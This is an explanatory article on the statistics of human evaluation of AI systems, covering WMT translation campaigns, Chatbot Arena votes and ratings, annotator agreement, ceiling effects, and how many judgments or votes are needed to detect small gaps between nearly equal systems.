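# Human Evaluation of Nearly Equal AI Systems: Sample Sizes and Ways to Cut Annotation Cost

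## How human judgments become a ranking of systems

Human evaluation means ranking AI systems by asking people to judge their outputs. Researchers rely on it for tasks such as translation and open-ended conversation, where one input has too many good answers to list in an answer key. A *system* here is anything whose outputs are ranked, such as a language model, an online translation service or even a human translator. An *item* is one input on which people compare systems, such as a paragraph to translate or a question to a chatbot. A *judgment* is one person's score for one output or choice between two outputs. Researchers collect judgments to estimate the *gap* between systems, which is the true difference in their average human score or in their rating.

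Automatic metrics, programs that score outputs without a human, cost far less than human evaluation. But a developer can tune a system to score well on a metric without readers finding its output equally good. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but human annotators then rated it well below the best systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it may have dropped because its developers used similar metrics as a training signal.

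People still decide the official rankings, and their judgments are noisy. A few dozen judgments are enough to show that one system is much better than another. But the best systems now often differ by a point or less on a 100-point scale, and noise can easily hide a difference that small.

### A translation campaign

WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and held its twentieth edition in 2025. Each year its organisers release a fixed set of texts, research teams and companies submit translations, and paid annotators judge them. The 2025 Czech-to-Ukrainian evaluation is small enough to show the whole process.

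The organisers gathered Czech news articles, transcribed speech, personal messages, school exercises and dialogues, and cut them into 452 segments, most of them around 100 words long. They sent about half the segments to annotators, choosing those on which the systems' translations differed most. More systems had entered than people could judge, so the organisers used automatic metrics to pick 18. They added a professional human translation as a nineteenth system.

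Seven linguists, researchers and students from Charles University in Prague judged the outputs. Each was a native speaker of one of the two languages and highly proficient in the other. They worked through tasks that took about an hour each and mixed outputs from several systems. Every output received two judgments, for a total of 450 per system and 8,550 overall. At an average of 36 seconds per judgment, this took roughly 86 hours for one language pair out of sixteen.

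The annotators scored every output from 0 to 100, and the organisers averaged each system's scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.9, GPT-4.1 92.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 91.8. The human translation came fifth with 90.1. Such small differences warrant caution. All seven annotators also scored the same batch of outputs, and the correlation between pairs of annotators on that batch averaged only 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

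### Three ways to score a translation

A protocol specifies what an annotator does with a system's output. WMT has changed its protocol several times since 2006, and three protocols matter for the current evidence. The same example is used for all three. It comes from the 2024 campaign, which Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The German source is "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben", and a system translated it as "He postponed the meeting again yesterday." The pronoun should be "They". The scores below are invented.

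In Direct Assessment (DA), which became WMT's official protocol in 2017, the annotator reads the source and the translation and gives a single score from 0 to 100. The score doesn't include the annotator's reasons. One annotator might give this sentence 70 because it reads well and keeps most of the meaning, while another might give it 45 because it names the wrong people.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks an expert to mark every error and label each with a category and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties for these errors to produce the overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the penalty at 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, except that a minor punctuation error gets 0.1 and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. "He" for "They" is a mistranslation that changes the meaning, so it counts as a major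 error, and the sentence scores −5 in the format WMT uses to publish such results.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two. The annotator marks "He" as a major error, without choosing a category, and then gives the whole output a score from 0 to 100, say 65. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), who introduced the protocol in *Error Span Annotation*, reasoned that annotators will score more accurately when they have just marked the errors and can still see them. The score enters the system's average, and the marks mainly help the annotator choose it. WMT adopted ESA for most languages in 2024, and the Czech-to-Ukrainian figures above are ESA scores. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive version that shows several systems' outputs for the same item on one screen.

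The protocol and annotators can change the order of the systems as well as the size of the gaps between them. Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated ten English-to-German translations from WMT 2020, three of them human. The original annotators, a mix of researchers and translators scoring from 0 to 100, had ranked one of the human translations last. Professional translators using MQM ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. Both the annotators and the protocol had changed, so either or both could explain the different ranking.

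Organisers also have to check whether annotators are paying attention. In 2024 WMT planted damaged copies of real outputs among the ordinary ones. The sentence above reappeared as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." If an annotator did not score a batch of damaged copies significantly lower than the originals, the organisers discarded that annotator's work on the task and gave the task to someone else. In the final data, 96% of the damaged copies scored lower than the originals. WMT dropped this check in 2025 as costly and unreliable, and used the shared batch instead.

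### A chatbot arena

A chatbot arena has no test set and pays no annotators. The best-known one, now called Arena, opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the multi-university collaboration LMSYS. It had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose pairwise votes because it would be hard to get a large, changing crowd to apply one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

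Later data support them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between votes. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Visitors were applying a stricter standard to the same models. Yet during 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. Because visitors' standards can shift in this way, comparing 0–100 scores from different years' campaigns is risky, even when the campaigns used the same protocol.

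To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each system one number, its rating, and a computer adjusts all the ratings together until the win rates they predict match the votes as closely as possible. Two systems that have never met can therefore still receive a predicted win rate, through opponents they have in common. On the usual scale the prediction depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

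win rate of the higher-rated system = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two systems with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%. A 10-point lead raises that to just 51.4%, a 100-point lead to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Adding the same number to every rating leaves these predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,182 means nothing without another rating to compare it with.

That figure comes from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a small arena of this kind to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. Before any correction for answer length and formatting, the top system had a rating of 1,182 and the runner-up 1,161. The formula converts this 21-point gap into a predicted win rate of 53%. Huang and colleagues counted a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, so a system that wins 54 votes out of 100, ties 20 and loses 26 has a win rate of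 64%.

WMT's organisers know which items each system was tested on and can test all systems on the same ones. Arena's prompts come from people asking their own questions, but each prompt normally goes to only two systems.

### Standard error, significance and power

Suppose two translation systems, A and B, translate the same 400 paragraphs, and an annotator scores both translations of each. In this *paired design*, subtracting B's score from A's for each paragraph removes the effect of some paragraphs being harder than others. A leads by 30 points on some paragraphs, B leads by 25 on others, and they are level on many. Suppose the differences average 1.5 points in A's favour and have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 20 points.

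A second evaluation with 400 new paragraphs would give a somewhat different average. The *standard error* measures how much the average would typically vary between such evaluations. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, here 20/√400, or 1 point. With four times as many paragraphs, it would be half a point.

A significance test computes the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if A and B were equally good. By convention, a result is *significant* when the p-value is below 5%, which happens when the average difference is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference of 1.5 points has a p-value of 13%, so it is not significant. An equivalent way to report the result is a 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it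 runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 points and so includes zero.

Such a test can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when the systems are equal, and the 5% threshold limits how often this happens. A false negative is a failure to detect a gap that exists. The threshold doesn't limit false negatives, whose frequency depends on the size of the gap relative to the standard error.

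*Power* is the probability that an evaluation finds a gap of a given size significant. In the example, power is 85% if A is truly 3 points better, 52% if A is 2 points better, and 17% if A is 1 point better. An evaluation of this size would usually miss a 1-point gap, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the systems are equal. An evaluation that did detect the gap would overstate it, because an observed lead must be nearly 2 points, about twice the true gap, to count as significant.

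WMT compares each pair of systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the score differences between two systems by size, ignoring direction, then checks whether the differences favouring one system hold more of the high ranks than expected by chance. In Czech-to-Ukrainian, it found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro (92.9) and GPT-4.1 (92.1), or between GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT (91.8), but it did find one between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT. WMT therefore published a range of places for each system: 1–2 for Gemini, 1–3 for GPT-4.1 and 2–3 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. It also groups neighbouring systems with overlapping ranges into clusters, and these three formed the top cluster.

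The test depends on how consistently one system beats the other from segment to segment, so a larger gap between averages does not guarantee a significant result. The human translation, which averaged 90.1, was significantly better than Claude 4 at 89.1 but not significantly better than DeepSeek-V3 at 89.0.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard, where Arena publishes its rating with a confidence interval and a range of possible ranks. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share first place.

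## What happens to scores as systems approach human quality

As systems approach the quality of a professional translator, the gaps between them shrink because they all make fewer errors. Scores also cluster at the top of the scale, which is called a *ceiling effect*. An annotator can't give more than 100, so two translations that both look flawless receive the same score even if one is slightly better. The noise in each judgment doesn't shrink with the gaps, so two annotators may still give the same translation 85 and 95 when the systems differ by only 1 point.

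A hypothetical evaluation of 400 paragraphs shows how these effects combine. On 300 paragraphs, systems A and B both translate perfectly and score 100. On the other 100, A leads by an average of 4 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of A's average lead on those 100 paragraphs is 2 points, so the lead is 2 standard errors, just enough to be significant. Including the 300 perfect paragraphs quadruples the number of judgments the organisers pay for, but it cuts A's average lead to 1 point and the standard error to about 0.5 points, so the lead is still about 2 standard errors.

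Real annotators sometimes give flawless translations less than 100. Suppose their scores for A and B on the 300 easy paragraphs differ at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. This noise raises the standard error over all 400 paragraphs to 0.67 points. A's lead is then only 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant, even though its lead on the hard paragraphs alone is.

### Near-perfect scores in 2024

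Most scores in the 2024 WMT campaign were close to 100. Kocmi and colleagues report that Czech-to-Ukrainian annotators marked only about one minor error in every five segments and one major error in every ten. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign's best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that at least one system reached that range on almost every text. Some texts left little room for the systems to differ, such as one that consisted of the single word "Washington".

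English-to-Spanish scores came closest to the maximum. The human translation averaged 95.3 and the best machine translation 93.4. In a separate MQM evaluation, the best Spanish system lost 0.12 points per segment, equivalent to about one minor error in every eight segments, while the best German system lost 1.58 points per segment.

The human translations no longer ranked clearly above those of the machine translation systems. Kocmi and colleagues report in their summary that the human translation was in the top cluster for seven of eleven language pairs, but their ranking tables show eight. In four of those eight, it shared the cluster with at least one system. In English-to-Ukrainian, three systems ranked above it.

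The top systems' scores were often very close. In English-to-Chinese, the best seven systems averaged between 88.9 and 89.6. The top eight formed only two clusters, while the five below them each formed their own. In English-to-German, where annotators used MQM, thirteen of the nineteen systems shared the top cluster. English-to-Icelandic systems were much easier to rank. The eleven systems formed nine clusters. The human translation averaged 93.1, the best machine 84.3 and the weakest 41.0.

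The campaign as a whole still separated more systems than the previous one. WMT's ESA evaluations sorted 114 systems into 59 clusters with about 750 judgments per system. In 2023, a protocol based on Direct Assessment sorted the same number of systems into 37 clusters with 1,400 judgments per system. Kocmi and colleagues caution that much else changed between the two years, so the new protocol may not explain all of the improvement. Many of the systems are also weak and easy to tell apart, so the number of clusters can rise even while the best systems remain tied.

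Part of the ceiling effect came from annotators missing errors rather than from the quality of the translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), experts re-annotated part of the English-to-Russian data at a slower pace and found many more errors. Their scores separated most of the eight systems. The original scores had left seven of them in one cluster.

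### Harder texts in 2025

WMT's organisers responded to the high scores by making the test harder. They looked for more complex source texts, partly with a program that predicts how difficult a text is to translate. The 2025 findings by Kocmi and colleagues, subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", cover 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the organisers collected 24 from language models and online translation services.

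For most segments, at least one system still scored between 90 and 100. But Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on individual segments. In their rankings, the top system averaged at least 90 in only five of the fourteen language pairs that WMT scored with ESA, so the rankings don't support their statement that the best system almost always achieves 90 or higher.

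Seven language pairs had ESA scores in both years. The table counts human translations as systems, and the number of systems within 2 points of the top includes the top system itself.

| Language pair | Top average, 2024 | Top average, 2025 | Systems within 2 points of the top, 2024 | Systems within 2 points of the top, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 93.0 | 92.9 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 19 |
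| English to Chinese | 89.6 | 88.4 | 8 of 13 | 3 of 19 |
| English to Czech | 92.9 | 88.7 | 3 of 16 | 2 of 20 |
| English to Icelandic | 93.1 | 87.5 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 19 |
| English to Japanese | 91.8 | 89.2 | 6 of 13 | 1 of 19 |
| English to Russian | 89.2 | 83.4 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 19 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.5 | 90.3 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 19 |

The highest average score fell in all seven language pairs, though by only 0.1 points in Czech-to-Ukrainian. The total number of systems within 2 points of the top in their pair fell from 29 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, even though WMT evaluated more systems. Both declines are what one would expect from harder texts, but the systems and many of the annotators also changed. WMT also calculated the averages differently, weighting each type of text equally in 2024 and each segment equally in 2025.

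Harder texts reduce the ceiling effect, but they don't guarantee a difference between two good systems. In English-to-Italian, the top four systems averaged between 78.7 and 79.4, far below the ceiling, and WMT found no significant differences among them. Evaluations can also distinguish between systems that both score high. In English-to-Serbian, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 94.2 and was significantly better than GPT-4.1, which averaged 92.5.

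One system stood alone in the top cluster in twelve of the sixteen language pairs. The total number of clusters varied greatly, with nineteen English-to-Icelandic systems forming fourteen and nineteen English-to-Chinese systems forming only three. One of the Chinese clusters held seventeen systems, with average scores from 88.2 down to 75.7. Its best and worst systems clearly differed, but the overlapping rank ranges of the systems between them linked the two. WMT used a different clustering rule in 2024, so the cluster counts for the two years are not comparable.

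WMT changed its method again in 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the new findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The 2026 data also show that "human quality" covers more than one level. They include translations that people wrote from scratch and translations that people made by editing existing ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that ranked the edited translations first or second in every language pair where they appeared, but gave the translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human readers may rank them differently.

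### Why annotators seem to agree less

Annotators can seem less reliable as systems improve, even if they judge as carefully as before. On the shared batches of the 2025 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues found an average correlation between annotators of 0.23 for English-to-Chinese and 0.28 for English-to-Japanese, but 0.69 for English-to-Icelandic and 0.85 for English-to-Bhojpuri. The systems also differed much more in quality in the last two languages, with average scores ranging from 10.5 to 87.5 in Icelandic and from 1.7 to 94.9 in Bhojpuri, compared with 70.5 to 88.4 in Chinese.

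A simple model shows why the two could be related. Suppose each score is the true quality of the output plus random noise, and two annotators have the same amount of noise. Then:

correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If annotator noise has a standard deviation of 15 points and output quality has a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between two annotators' scores is 20²/(20² + 15²), or 0.64. If the outputs become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 10, the correlation drops to 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31, even though the annotators are just as noisy as before.

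The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale. In English-to-Maasai, every system averaged below 10, including the human translation, and the correlation was 0.17. English-to-Ukrainian is an exception, with system averages between 79.8 and 90.3 but a correlation of 0.64. However, it had only two annotators, while English-to-Chinese had 39. Differences between groups of annotators probably explain part of the variation, so a low correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the annotators were careless or the outputs were similar.

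### Rising standards among arena voters

Whether a ceiling effect occurs also depends on what annotators consider good enough for a top score. If annotators become stricter as systems improve, scores may stay well below the maximum but will no longer show how much the systems have improved.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted "both are bad" about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of the time) as in May 2023 (19.4%), even though the models had improved. Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have a win rate of about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Visitors who vote "both are bad" are judging the two answers against their own standard as well as against each other. Over the whole period, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so more than a third of votes named no winner.

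Chen and colleagues measured how much harsher the votes on unchanged models had become. They used dated versions that companies promise not to alter and models with published weights, and excluded product names whose underlying model a company might change. They estimated how votes changed from month to month within each of the remaining 2,231 pairs of models, so that the arrival of better models could not affect the result.

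For the same pair of systems, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period, so the 17.8-point rise combines many shorter, overlapping comparisons. The estimates for 2023 are also less certain because 92% of the votes were from 2024. In 2024 alone, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

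The visitors might not have been the cause. They could have started asking harder questions, or companies could have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model. Arena also changed its voting page several times. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility:

- **Prompts:** Adjusting for the language, length, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Among easy English prompts with a single question and answer, it was 1.30 points.
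- **Models:** A change in how a company runs a model often alters the length of its answers. Among dated models whose answer length stayed stable, the rise was 0.97 points a month, the smallest in any of the checks.
- **Voting page:** Comparing only votes cast between one change to the page and the next gave a rise of 1.03 points a month.

So more than half of the original rise remained even in the check that reduced it most. The checks cover different models and months, so this is only a rough guide to how much of the rise came from the visitors. The data also include only labels for features such as language and difficulty, not the prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways the labels don't cover.

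Tracking individual visitors gives more direct evidence that they became stricter. Among those who voted over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. New visitors also started out stricter. For each month later that a visitor arrived, their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". A change in who was visiting can't explain the rise within individual visitors' votes, although the data identify visitors by network address, which several people may share.

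Chen and colleagues also checked whether visitors were only reacting to the last good answer they had seen. Visitors who had just seen an answer from a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote. This is consistent with standards that rise gradually as people use better systems, on Arena or elsewhere. The votes can't show whether visitors expected more from an answer or had become better at noticing its flaws.

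### Comparing votes from different months

A rise in "both are bad" votes can make an unchanged model appear to have gotten worse. Chen and colleagues looked separately at eighteen models with many votes and found a significant rise in such votes for seventeen of them. Someone tracking any one of those seventeen on its own might have concluded that it was declining.

Choices between two answers were more stable. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner held steady in 2024, but in 2023 it at one point fell 9.4 percentage points below its May level. That figure comes from few votes on a small set of early models.

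Ratings can also drift if "both are bad" votes count as half a win for each side, as they do in the ratings of Chen and colleagues. Suppose 70% of votes name a winner, and the stronger model always wins two-thirds of those. Including half-wins, its win rate is 62%, which gives it a lead of 83 rating points. If the share of votes that name a winner drops to 56%, about as large a fall as occurred between January and August 2024, its win rate falls to 59% and its lead to 66 points. The stronger model still ranks first, but its rating lead shrinks by a fifth even though neither model has changed.

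One remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the evaluation and measure how the votes on them shift each month. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same eighteen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift only from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that saved answers to fixed prompts would work even better, because the questions would also stay the same.

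A translation campaign could do this by mixing some of the previous year's translations in with the new ones. Without such a check, harder texts, stricter annotators or both could explain why the top average score for English-to-Russian fell from 89.2 to 83.4.

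## How many judgments a difference of a given size requires

The earlier example evaluation, with 400 paragraphs, had only a 17% chance of detecting a 1-point gap. Organisers can calculate how many paragraphs would give a better chance before paying any annotators. To do this, they choose a significance threshold, the power they want and the smallest gap they want to detect, and estimate how much the score differences will vary.

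### From a gap to a number of items

When systems A and B translate the same n paragraphs, A's average lead has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences. The lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed lead would fall above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore:

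gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

Solving for n gives the number of items:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × σ² / gap²

The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same formula for automatically scored tests. In his example, scores range from 0 to 1, the differences have a variance of 1/9, and detecting a gap of 0.03 requires 969 questions.

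A stricter significance threshold or higher power increases n moderately. Moving from 5% to 1% significance raises the first z value to 2.58 and requires 49% more items. Moving from 80% to 90% power raises the second z value to 1.28 and requires 34% more. The size of the gap has a much larger effect. Detecting a gap half as large with the same power requires four times as many items, because the standard error must also be halved.

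The table uses 5% significance, 80% power and a standard deviation of 20 points. It converts judgments to hours at 36 seconds each, the average in the 2025 Czech-to-Ukrainian evaluation.

| True gap | Items | Judgments, two per item | Annotator hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 196 | 392 | 4 |
| 2 points | 785 | 1,570 | 16 |
| 1 point | 3,140 | 6,280 | 63 |
| 0.5 points | 12,560 | 25,120 | 251 |

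These figures are for one pair of systems. They assume the items are independent and that the test behaves like a comparison of averages, which is only roughly true of WMT's Wilcoxon test.

The standard deviation of 20 is only an illustration. With 10 points, a 1-point gap would take 785 items, and with 30 points about 7,060. The right value depends on how noisy the scores are and how strongly the two systems' scores rise and fall together:

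variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) measured a standard deviation of 28 to 30 points for single Direct Assessment judgments at WMT between 2016 and 2019. If two systems each had a standard deviation of 29 and their scores on the same items had a correlation of 0.5, the differences between their paired scores would also have a standard deviation of 29. Reducing that to 20 would require a correlation of 0.76. Scores crowded near the top of the scale vary less, so the standard deviation may be smaller in a campaign with strong systems. Organisers can estimate it from an earlier campaign with the same protocol.

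Many standard sample-size calculators assume that each system is tested on separate items, and they report the number of items per system. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to adapt it to a paired design gives about half the items needed, because it includes the variance of only one system's scores, while the variance of a difference includes both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30. The textbook formula and two popular programs report 736 items per system. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 515, but the correct number of shared items is 1,028.

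### From a rating gap to a number of votes

Votes need no separate estimate of the standard deviation. A vote that names a winner has only two outcomes, so its variance depends on the win rate alone, and it is close to 1/4 when two systems are nearly equal. With *margin* for the distance between the stronger system's win rate and 50%, written as a proportion, the formula becomes:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² / (4 × margin²)

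Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning preference studies, usually with 90% power. The table uses 80% power so that its numbers can be compared with those for scores. The last column adds votes that name no winner, assuming a rate of 35.7%, which Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena for ties and "both are bad" votes combined.

| Rating gap | Stronger system's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | Total votes needed |
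|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 | 156 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 384 | 598 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,370 | 3,690 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,480 | 14,700 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,900 | 58,900 |

Close comparisons also produce more ties, so they require even more votes. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs whose win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%. The number of votes needed can also rise over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose and the share of votes for a winner fell, while the share of ties stayed the same. In the fourteen pairs where "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, if 18.7% of votes were ties, collecting 100 decisive votes would have taken 152 votes at first and 172 later.

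The table assumes that ratings are calculated from decisive votes only. If a leaderboard instead counts each tie as half a win, a 100-point gap means a win rate of 64% with those half-wins included. When 35.7% of votes have no winner, the stronger system must win 72% of the decisive votes to reach 64%. Detecting that lead takes only about 64 votes, including those without a winner. Organisers therefore need to know how a leaderboard treats ties before they use a rating gap to estimate how many votes they need.

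The small arena of Huang and colleagues counts a vote with no winner as half a win for each chatbot. If such votes were as common there as in Chatbot Arena, detecting the 21-point gap between its top two chatbots would take about 1,400 votes comparing those two directly. The study's ratings used 795 votes in one stage and 1,096 in the other, across all the chatbots. Results against shared opponents add some information about the top two, but the evidence for their order is weak.

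A developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one may need fewer votes than the rating gap suggests. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that 44% of votes between versions of one model named no winner, compared with 35% between unrelated models. But when voters chose between related models, they favoured the stronger one more often than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The formula requires 185 decisive votes at 60.3%, but only 91 at 64.7%.

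Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare two similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better one easier to pick. They estimate that votes between versions of the same model are as one-sided as a 37% larger rating gap would predict. Detecting a 10-point gap between versions would then take about 5,050 decisive votes, or 9,000 votes including ties, which are more common between versions. Unrelated models would take 14,600 votes including ties. The saving is uncertain because the estimate fell from 37% to 19% when they counted ties as half-wins, and a smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 24%.

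### The smallest gap a fixed budget can detect

Often the budget is fixed and the organisers want to know what it can achieve. The same formula, solved for the gap, gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap that the evaluation will find significant with the chosen power:

minimum detectable effect = (z for significance + z for power) × σ / √n

The smallest difference detectable at 5% significance with 80% power is 2.80 standard errors. The next table again starts from a standard deviation of 20 points, then halves the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to 14.1 points.

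| Items | Minimum detectable effect | With half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 6,400 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

Halving the variance lowers the minimum detectable effect by only 29%, because that effect is proportional to the square root of the variance (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Doubling the number of items lowers it by the same amount. A better protocol or more careful annotators can therefore halve the budget needed to detect a given gap, but the same improvement would not allow organisers to detect much smaller gaps. To detect gaps half as large with the same number of items, they would have to cut the variance by three-quarters.

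The 2025 Czech-to-Ukrainian evaluation covered about 225 segments. If the differences between two systems' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be 1.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by 0.8 points, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,230 segments under the same assumption. On Arena, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. If those were 1,000 decisive votes between the same two models, they could reliably reveal a gap of about 31 rating points, but in practice a model's votes are spread across many opponents.

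A smaller gap can still be significant, as the 1.1-point difference between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT was. An observed gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors, well below the 2.80 needed for reliable detection. Kotawala gives the example of two models that differed by 0.46 percentage points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 4.9%, just under the 5% threshold. But the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power, so a repeat with new questions could easily miss it.

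Collecting more judgments reduces only the errors that are independent of each other. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. If every vote had a correlation of 0.001 with every other, for instance because the voters shared a taste that other users lack, no number of votes would be enough. Lee found no sign of correlation among votes on the same prompt, but almost every prompt occurred only once for a given pair of models, so the check was unlikely to detect any.

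### Human evaluations that were too small

Researchers rarely did these calculations before 2020. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. It collected 117 comparisons of a new model with the best existing one, drawn from 41 papers, and converted all ratings to a 0 to 1 scale. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three people rate each item, but 34% of the experiments didn't report the number of ratings per item.

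Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation, because a simple formula can't easily handle annotators who differ in how harshly they score and in which systems they prefer. The method works in four steps:

1. Assume a true gap and realistic amounts of variation between items, between annotators and between repeated ratings.
2. Generate an artificial set of ratings from those assumptions.
3. Run the planned significance test on it.
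4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the test finds the gap. That share is the power.

One power analysis used estimates of variation from several large datasets in which many people had rated the same outputs. Under the variation typical of most of these datasets, three annotators and 100 items gave adequate power only for gaps of about 0.2 or more, equivalent to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Even under the lowest variation, detecting a gap of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item. The datasets were chosen for availability and were not a representative sample, but typical designs fell so far short of adequate power that correcting moderate errors in the estimates wouldn't make them adequate.

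Significant results from small evaluations overstate small gaps, and some favour the wrong system. If A were truly half a point better in the 400-paragraph example, the evaluation would produce a significant result only 8% of the time, and about one in eleven of those results would favour B. Card and colleagues warn that if researchers publish mainly significant results, these errors will distort the literature.

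### Limits that better annotators cannot remove

Wei and Jia asked how much, at most, hiring better annotators could help with noisy judgments. They used Direct Assessment data from WMT 2016 to 2019 for 261 systems translating into English. Some outputs had received several judgments, so they could use the disagreement on the same output to measure how much of the variance came from annotators rather than from real differences in quality between outputs.

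In 2019, single judgments had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. Without annotator noise, it would still have been 19.3, because a system translates some sentences better than others. A noiseless annotator would therefore replace only about 2.2 ordinary ones. Wei and Jia calculated that even with such an annotator, detecting a 1-point gap at 5% significance and 95% power would take at least 10,000 judgments. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

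Their calculation treats the two systems' scores as separate samples, but a paired design needs fewer judgments. If the true scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would halve the number, though thousands would still be needed. The noiseless annotator also has the average taste of the crowd workers and researchers who did the scoring. Professional translators notice different errors, so they might see a larger gap between the same two systems.

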